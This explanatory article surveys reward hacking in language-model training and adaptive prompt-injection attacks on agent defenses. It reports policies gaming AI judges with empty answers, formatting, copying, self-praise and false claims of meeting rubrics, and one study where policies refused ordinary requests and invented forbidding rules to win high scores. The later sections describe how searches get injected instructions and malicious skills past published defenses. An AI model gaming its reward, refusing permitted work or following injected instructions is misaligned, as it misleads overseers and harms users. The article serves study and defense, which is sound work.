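An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B shows the effect in a language model. Each prompt came with two formatting rules, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one rule was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easier rule. With the stricter reward, the policy learned both rules in about half the runs and neither in the rest, because it had to produce a fully correct answer by chance before it could learn from one. When the rules were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

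### Adjusting accuracy for harm

Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues propose ignoring a mistake if the worse answer scores below the policy's average on that prompt. If a reward model gives the better answer 0.2 and the worse one 0.3, but the policy averages 0.6, training would make both answers less likely, so the mistake doesn't count.

They tested this measure by training four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. ArmoRM again supplied the reference scores. They measured each reward model's accuracy on the prompts used in training and on RewardBench 2. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in reference score, calculated from their published results.

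| Trained model | Ordinary accuracy, training prompts | Adjusted accuracy, training prompts | Ordinary accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | just under 0.40 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The adjustment clearly helped only with the two Llama models. With 13 reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.3 runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so even those improvements could be luck. Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on those answers weren't the main problem.

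The adjusted measure was more useful for picking a single reward model. With both Llama models, the reward model with the highest adjusted accuracy produced the largest gain of the 13, while the one with the highest ordinary accuracy produced 74% and 82% of that gain. With OLMo, however, the reward model with the highest adjusted accuracy produced 78% of the best gain, slightly less than the one with the highest ordinary accuracy.

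For all four models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain from training less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and the training prompts. With OLMo, the reward model most accurate on RewardBench 2 produced the smallest gain, and the two least accurate produced the largest.

One of those two was InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, which was the best choice for OLMo but made two of the other policies much worse. After training against it, Llama 3.2 1B won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting version, according to a GPT judge, and Qwen3 won 19%. Yet the reward model had ranked 83% of the pairs on the training prompts correctly, about average for the 13.

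### Slow training and overoptimization are different problems

A collapse like that looks more like the policy exploiting the reward model's errors than like slow learning. A developer facing this kind of overoptimization should stop training earlier. When the reward model's scores are too similar or the policy is stuck on a mediocre answer, neither the proxy score nor true quality moves much, even though the policy isn't exploiting any error. The developer should then train for longer or change the reward model. Developers can't tell from an offline accuracy score which problem to expect.

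*Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the automatic checkers used in mathematics and coding. It scores a checker by the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones scores 0.6. The paper finds that as long as this score is positive, errors mainly affect how long training takes rather than its final result.

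But the difference is an average, so a checker with a high value might still accept one kind of wrong answer every time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes how training against a fixed, imperfect checker can increase the reward while reducing correctness.

The reward model that performs best in a short trial may be the wrong choice for a long training run. In the Pythia experiments, the ordinary reward models that did well early leveled off sooner than the reference scores did, and longer training could make true quality fall. The more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true quality with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

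## What happens when an AI judge becomes the target?

A search for high scores can exploit AI judges as well as reward models. Early evidence about AI judges came from public leaderboards, where a high score from the judge can bring developers publicity.

### Length bias and a reply that ignored the question

AlpacaEval's AI judge was validated against 20,000 human annotations. It still favored long answers, so a developer could raise a model's win rate by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, described in *RainbowPO* (2024), that uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and the human votes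 on Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

That correlation comes from models whose developers were mostly trying to build good assistants. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The length correction removed one known bias, but the reply exploited a different weakness.

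### Judges that accept empty answers

The null model was designed to fool judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that did so by accident. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a reference solution and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The run collapsed when the policy learned to write a short phrase announcing a solution and then stop, which the judge kept marking as correct. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply.

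Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and phrases like those the policy had found. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them across five sets of questions, and how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one empty answer on any one set.

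| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added to its training data | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

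Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more than Qwen2.5-7B did, but accepted empty answers five times as often. The agreement test couldn't detect this because its 500 answers came from a model's attempts to solve the problems.

The last row shows the researchers' fix. They generated 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary judgments. None of the ten test answers appeared in this training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of specific answers to reject. Most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary judgments, though, and the fragments mattered more for the worst case. The test was also still a fixed list of weaknesses the researchers already knew about.

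Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked very well in mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on one set of school problems. Perhaps the model had been solving the problem itself and checking its own solution against the reference. But on a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Many such questions also can't be graded without seeing them.

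### Which flaw will training find?

A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the flawed answer and the judge then rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure. It is the number of rewarded responses that a flaw can expect per training step:

exposure = N · p · a

A flaw's exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of them that have the flaw, and a is the share of flawed responses that the judge accepts. With N at 256, as in the experiments, a flaw that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5. A flaw that appears in only 0.1% of responses but that the judge accepts 95% of the time has an exposure of about 0.24, so the model should learn it later in training.

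Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems against seven judges and tracking 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer. The model wrote such answers unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so in nearly all the runs the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that contained them. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit at least one flaw, and the first it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first flaw in six of these 12 runs, and the model's tendency to write each kind of answer predicted it in two.

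The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading predictor of whether policies would exploit them. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and had an accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three.

The rarity of these answers also explains why a high agreement rate is so uninformative. If one appears 19 times in 174,760 responses, a test with 500 ordinary responses has about a 5% chance of including one. Training draws far more responses and makes the rewarded ones more common, but it needs enough of them to start with. The policies had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a flaw before they began exploiting it, and one policy without the special fine-tuning wrote only five such answers in 76,800 responses and didn't exploit any flaw. A run of a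 few hundred steps without exploitation therefore doesn't show that the judge will hold up in a longer run, or with a policy that tends to write different answers.

The policy exploited the judge only on problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO, the training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so GRPO strongly reinforces it.

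Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. Once most of a policy's answers exploit one flaw, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. In four runs with two planted flaws, the policy first exploited the one the judge accepted less often. In three of the four, it began to exploit the other flaw 10 to 130 steps later, and that flaw had replaced the first by step 300. A developer who audits a judge this way learns which flaw to fix first, but would have to repeat the audit after fixing it.

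### Biases toward features of good answers

A bias can also favor a feature that good answers often have, like the citations in the earlier example of a judge grading essays. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues list such naturally occurring correlations among the reasons training can amplify bad patterns even when a learned metric does well on its own data. Such a bias lowers a judge's agreement with people only slightly, and may even raise it.

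In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge. They used an ordinary AI judge's score as the reference and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words, a format, a blessing or self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner if the feature was about as common in good answers as in poor ones during the first 60 steps, and later if it was more common in poor ones. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that training that improves the answers also makes the features typical of good answers more common, so the model receives the bonus more often.

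Training against a biased judge could make the model much worse. Training against the unbiased judge raised the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

Such an exploit can also appear suddenly in one run and in no other. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small Qwen model whose judged accuracy on factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95% around step 400. Only 6.7% of the responses the judge marked correct contained the right answer. The model had learned a style of headings, bullet points and bold text that the judge accepted. The three other models tested looked normal, and so did runs with every other mix of rewards.

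### Rewards for sticking to the sources

Many assistants answer questions from retrieved documents, and developers want them to assert only what the documents support. One possible reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker model finds supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a policy can raise this reward by copying. If the documents support a share c of the copied sentences and a share o of the model's own, and a share s of all sentences are copied, the reward is

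o + s · (c − o)

On one dataset, human annotators found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the models' own sentences lacked support. At those rates, copying 80% of sentences instead of 40% would raise the reward from 92% to 96%, even though the model's own sentences would be no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, alone and with two common defenses. In the table, exact match measures how often the model's answer contains the known correct answer.

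| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length (words) | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Optimizing the reward alone produced short, mostly copied answers, which were correct much less often. Each defense stopped the growth in copying, but the policy raised the reward in other ways. With the penalty for copying, it refused to answer most questions, and 67.4% of its sentences were so empty that the question alone supported them, such as a statement that a song exists in reply to a question about that song.

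GRPO contributes to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same weight. Of the sentences whose probability changed, 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the well-supported original ones became more likely, so GRPO treated the two kinds almost alike. Pham and colleagues therefore score each sentence separately and give credit only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question does, and the documents support it. Across four models and five collections of questions, this typically cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. Two AI judges comparing whole answers rated the result about equal to the untrained model's. They did not prefer any of the other trained policies to the untrained model, even though all of those policies had a higher reward.

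Even a perfect faithfulness checker would miss some errors, because the retrieved document may be the wrong one. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a screening system for environmental law, notes that a report can count as faithful even when it cites a wrongly retrieved condition.

Other rewards can be raised by padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual* (2026) found that true but irrelevant claims raised a reward that counts supported claims. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models had to explain a decision by citing the facts behind it. A lenient scorer gave full marks to an explanation that cited eight facts, five of them irrelevant to the decision, while an exact check gave it 0.55.

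A policy can also stop giving final answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model on a proxy for good legal reasoning. The model's citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, while its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Almost all of that drop came from the model stating a final answer less often, 10.9% of the time after training compared with 90% before.

As with reward models, a checker's accuracy doesn't show whether a policy can learn from it. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkers for medical question answering and found that successful learning depended on how the checkers' outputs were spread during training.

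### Rubrics as rewards

Rubric scoring can be exploited even though the judge checks one concrete criterion at a time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a weakness in the weighted sum usually used to combine the verdicts. Suppose a medical rubric has ten criteria worth ten points each. An answer that doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance loses ten points, but it can gain twenty by reminding the patient to rest and drink water if the rubric lists both. These reminders are also much easier for a model to learn.

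Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics raised its score on rubrics of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same AI judge graded both, so a change of judge can't explain the difference. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The trained model wrote four times as much, but cutting its answers by 42% didn't restore the score. In dialogue and creative writing, however, both judges preferred the trained models.

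The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion. If a group has three criteria and the policy meets each of the other two half the time, independently, then meeting the third adds only a quarter of the group's weight to the expected reward. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss. The full method also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the rubrics. Both scores are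 higher than with ordinary rubric training, but the score on the physicians' criteria is still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

A policy can also raise its grade by claiming to have satisfied the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly made such claims even when the requested derivation was missing. After 600 steps, the judge gave full marks to all eight responses to a prompt in 41.2% of cases, and equal scores give GRPO no training signal. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), rubric training made a model's stories more repetitive, and training on the model's own verdicts led it to insert stray symbols mid-sentence.

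### Do stronger judges resist longer?

Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps against judges of various sizes that imitated their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Among judges that scored without reasoning first, larger ones generally took longer to exploit and led to a higher peak score from the reference judge. By the end, though, policies had exploited all of them, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

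Judges that reasoned before scoring gave very different results. The table shows how well several judges agreed with the reference on a fixed test and what happened to the policies. The agreement scores are Krippendorff's alpha times 100, which also corrects for chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
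| The same, with rubrics written by the reference | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, not shown the reference's reasoning | 85.1 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement failed as an optimization target. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than one point, but only one of them produced policies that the reference rated highly.

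Those high ratings came from another exploit. After 700 to 1,000 training steps, the policies' reference scores began to climb much faster. The researchers read the answers and found that the policies were refusing ordinary requests, inventing rules that forbade them, and adding text that praised the refusals. The reference judge rated these answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark, which preferred the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained this way to the benchmark's baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. That placed the policy just behind OpenAI's o3.

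One explanation is that a judge trained on the reference's reasoning inherits its weaknesses, so exploits that work on the judge tend to work on the reference too. The judge's resistance to simple exploits may also have kept training going long enough for the policy to find one that worked on stronger judges.

A common precaution is to train against one judge and evaluate with another. *MEMENTO* (2026), a system that helps AI agents work through long texts, adopted this precaution after its policies frequently exploited the training judge. It also screens answers for hedging, odd symbols and excessive length before grading them. A second judge can catch exploits that work only on the first, but the trick Liu and colleagues found worked on a Qwen judge and two OpenAI models. A person would have noticed it immediately, since the policy used it in all 100 answers the researchers read.

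## Why do safety filters pass fixed tests and fail against attackers who adapt?

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies began to exploit a flaw only after they had been rewarded for it hundreds of times. An attacker needs only one input that gets past a safety filter, and the usual test replays recorded attacks without searching for such an input.

Suppose a test covers 100 forbidden tasks with 20 recorded attacks on each, and 20 of the 2,000 attacks get through. The attack success rate is 1% per attempt, but the successful attacks let attackers accomplish anywhere from 1% of the tasks, if all 20 target the same one, to 20%, if each targets a different one. Attacks outside the test could also work, so all 100 tasks could have a working attack even though the measured success rate is 1%.

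Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out an asymmetry. To show that a defense fails, a tester has to find one way past it, but its developer has to show that no attack can succeed. The same contrast appears in two ways of training a classifier. Ordinary training minimizes

average over examples x of loss(x)

while a method called adversarial training minimizes

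average over examples x of the maximum of loss(x + δ)

where δ ranges over all the changes an attacker could make to x within some limit. A fixed test estimates an average of the first kind. Against an attacker who adapts, the maximum matters, and somebody has to search for it. A weak search finds too small a maximum, which makes the defense look stronger than it is.

### Lessons from image classifiers

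Researchers encountered this problem with image classifiers years before chatbots became common. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. Many developers reported that their defenses withstood such images, and other researchers then broke those defenses with attacks designed for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts this history. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods, Athalye and colleagues got past seven of nine defenses accepted at a 2018 conference, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined in 2020.

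Many of the original tests had searched for images that fool the classifier by changing an image step by step along the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless, so the searches got stuck even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Searches designed for these defenses reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the seventh. Some of these figures come from tests without the adversarial training that the developers had proposed adding.

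The paper also lists signs that a search has failed, rather than that the defense has succeeded. One is a success rate below 100% when the tester can change an image without limit. Others are that a search with access to the classifier's internals does worse than one without it, or that random guessing finds adversarial examples the search missed.

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims about adversarial training, one of the other two defenses. This method trains a classifier on adversarial examples found against its current version, so the attacks change as the classifier does. The trained classifier was still only 47% accurate under attack on a standard set of small images, where an ordinary network reached 95% without an attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training also scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy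 on ordinary images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against recorded attacks or general-purpose searches with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they expected to work best against each defense, including automated search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and human contestants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

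MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The reported success rate of attacks against it was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, and the adaptive search raised that to 96%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change how the agent's prompt presents untrusted text. Against these defenses, the benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while the search had rates above 95%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed against the search in 100% of cases.

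The table shows results on AgentDojo for two of the agents' underlying models. Each rate is the share of attacked scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The search succeeded in a scenario if it found a working injection within 800 queries.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
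| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defense. A developer who added any of these defenses to that model could report a perfect score even though the defense had contributed nothing.

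Nasr and colleagues warn that when a defense stops almost every attack in a public benchmark, it often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat with new attacks. MetaSecAlign fits that description, but the Gemini results don't. PIGuard and MELON had the lowest rates under both the fixed attack and the search, and the rank correlation between the two Gemini columns is 0.83. The fixed test did not accurately predict how often attackers would succeed, but it ranked the defenses fairly well. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

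Some of the gap comes from the number of tries rather than from adaptation, because the fixed attack was a single template while the search could keep trying. But the search rarely needed all the queries it was allowed. Across the eight rows and four models, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries.

Automated attackers also optimize a proxy score and, like any other policy, they can exploit it. One attacker in these experiments learned to raise its score without meaningfully getting past the defense, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand.

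### People and automated search

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. For each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them and the fixed attack in none.

This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. However, the contestants were more efficient as a group, and they weren't told which defenses might be present.

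Usually, only a small share of submissions succeeded. With MELON protecting a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% did, which was enough to break the defense. Comparing defenses by this share can also be misleading. For five of six models, the share was larger with PromptGuard than without it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so they had a reason to keep submitting variations of one that already worked, which could raise the share.

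### How large is the gap in newer tests?

*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) tests agents that use a web browser and reports that recorded injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. Results on the recorded attacks were also a poor guide to how the agents ranked against revised ones. Kimi K2 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 5 on recorded attacks (0.59% versus 2.05%), but with revised attacks Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable of the seven agents and Sonnet 5 the least.

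The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be much smaller in absolute terms. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attacks, run in campaigns of 50,000, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive search succeeded 2.72% to 8.19% of the time, depending on the model version. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest adaptive rate, and the study attributes much of its advantage to its refusing to engage at all. A later point release had the highest, so a developer can't assume that one version's result applies to the next.

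*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested each defense against five kinds of fixed attack and six kinds of adaptive attack on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack of each type. The last row is the paper's own defense, RETA.

| Defense | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
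|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

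Averaged over the seven existing defenses, the highest rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen and from 12.4% to 23.9% on Llama. On both models, the rate more than doubled for the three defenses that had looked best under fixed attacks (PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign), but not for any of the other four. On Llama, PIGuard had the lowest rate of the seven under fixed attacks and the highest under adaptive ones, where it did no better than having no defense. The rate for Prompt Sandwiching, which had looked mediocre, hardly changed. These results support the warning about near-zero benchmark rates much better than the Gemini results do.

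The fixed and adaptive rates come from different samples. He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, to save computing power, so one case changes an adaptive rate by 2.5 percentage points. They also aimed to choose cases in which a fixed attack had already worked against the undefended model, which should raise the adaptive rates. Even without a defense, the highest rate was 11.3 points higher under adaptive attack on Qwen and 4.5 points higher on Llama. Part of the 20.1-point and 11.5-point gaps is therefore not due to attackers getting around a particular defense.

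The adaptive attacks were fairly weak, though. The best one broke the undefended Qwen model in only 57.5% of the 40 cases, even though the researchers had chosen those cases because simple fixed attacks could succeed on them. The adaptive attacks' success rates are therefore better read as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

### When a defense learns from known attacks

Developers often build a defense using known attacks and then test it on similar ones. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI, for example, are classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. If the test attacks resemble the training attacks, a low attack success rate mostly shows that the classifier learned its training data.

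He and colleagues measured the effect of the training attacks while developing RETA. When they trained the Qwen model on fixed attacks alone, their strongest adaptive search still succeeded in 50.0% of cases, compared with 57.5% against the untrained model. Training on attacks generated by another model lowered this to 17.5%, and the full method lowered it to 7.5%.

Training on generated attacks helped only if the attacks were varied. In a pilot experiment that rewarded the attacking model only for success, its attacks settled into two patterns. After training on these attacks, the Qwen model resisted both patterns better, but the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore also rewards the attacking model for using strategies that its earlier attacks don't cover.

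RETA trains the agent to reason, before each action, about whether that action follows from what the user asked for. Averaged over the six adaptive attacks, the success rate was 2.92% on Qwen (7 of 240 attempts) and 3.75% on Llama (9 of 240), compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defense. RETA also made the agent less useful in some situations. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen agent completed the user's task 55.8% of the time with RETA and 69.2% of the time with MetaSecAlign, partly because RETA sometimes made it reject information that the task required.

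These results are promising, but RETA's developers ran the attacks themselves, on small models and with limited budgets. Several of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' own tests.

### SkillSonar before and after attackers adapt

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, tested a guard called SkillSonar on fixed attacks and again after attackers had adapted to it. SkillSonar protects agents that load "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. A malicious skill can make an agent leak secrets or damage files while carrying out an ordinary request. SkillSonar is itself a skill that tells the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's task and then go ahead, find a safer way or ask the user for confirmation.

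The researchers improved the SkillSonar guard automatically, using feedback from attacks in four families of risk, and held out two other families to test whether it would generalize. It appeared to, since with the GLM-5 model it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 48.2% to 10.4% in the first four families and from 60.6% to 11.5% in the two held-out ones.

An attacking agent then revised its malicious skills over three rounds, using feedback on each attempt. After those rounds, the attacks succeeded 45.1% of the time without SkillSonar and 22.9% of the time with it. Both conditions had the same number of rounds and the same budget, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. SkillSonar had prevented about four-fifths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about half of the adapted ones. Testing on held-out families of risk had not predicted this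 drop, because those attacks were new to SkillSonar but not designed to get past it.

SkillSonar's remaining protection varied by type of attack. It lowered the success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for skills that misrepresent what they do. The overall figure of 22.9% may be too optimistic, because an attacker who can choose among these goals would choose misrepresentation, and because three rounds give an attacker few chances to adapt.

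### How strong was the attacker?

Two tests of the same defense can give very different results. MetaSecAlign failed in 96% of scenarios when Nasr and colleagues tested it, but in at most 25% of cases when He and colleagues did. The second group's strongest search had a budget of 200 queries, compared with 800 for the first. The smaller budget probably mattered little, because half of the first group's successful searches against MetaSecAlign needed 37 queries or fewer.

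The choice of models is a more likely explanation. Nasr and colleagues attacked a version with 70 billion parameters and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, while He and colleagues attacked versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even without the defense, the 8-billion-parameter agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent couldn't carry out the injected instructions.

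*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested the same agents against increasingly capable attacking models, from Gemini Flash 3.6 to Gemini 4 Argon, and the agents' measured robustness fell as the attacker improved. A longer search doesn't necessarily make up for a weak method. An existing attack tool broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and changing the number of turns it could take didn't seem to help. The paper's own adaptive attacker broke 6 of the 80 within 25 queries.

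Attackers also do better when they know more about the system. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacks were stronger when the attacker could read the agent's reasoning. Keeping a filter secret may therefore give a company some protection, but only until the details leak or an attacker works them out.

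An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, tested a published attack method that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defense, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive search with a limited budget sometimes did worse than a fixed attack.

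### Recognizing attacks or limiting actions

Most of the defenses so far try to recognize an attack by its wording or its effect on the model. An attacker can keep the same goal and change whatever the defense looks for. RETA and SkillSonar instead compare the agent's actions with the user's request, which the attacker can't edit. This may be why RETA did comparatively well. But the model that makes the comparison has still read the attacker's text. In some of RETA's remaining failures, the agent correctly described an injected instruction as untrusted but then carried it out.

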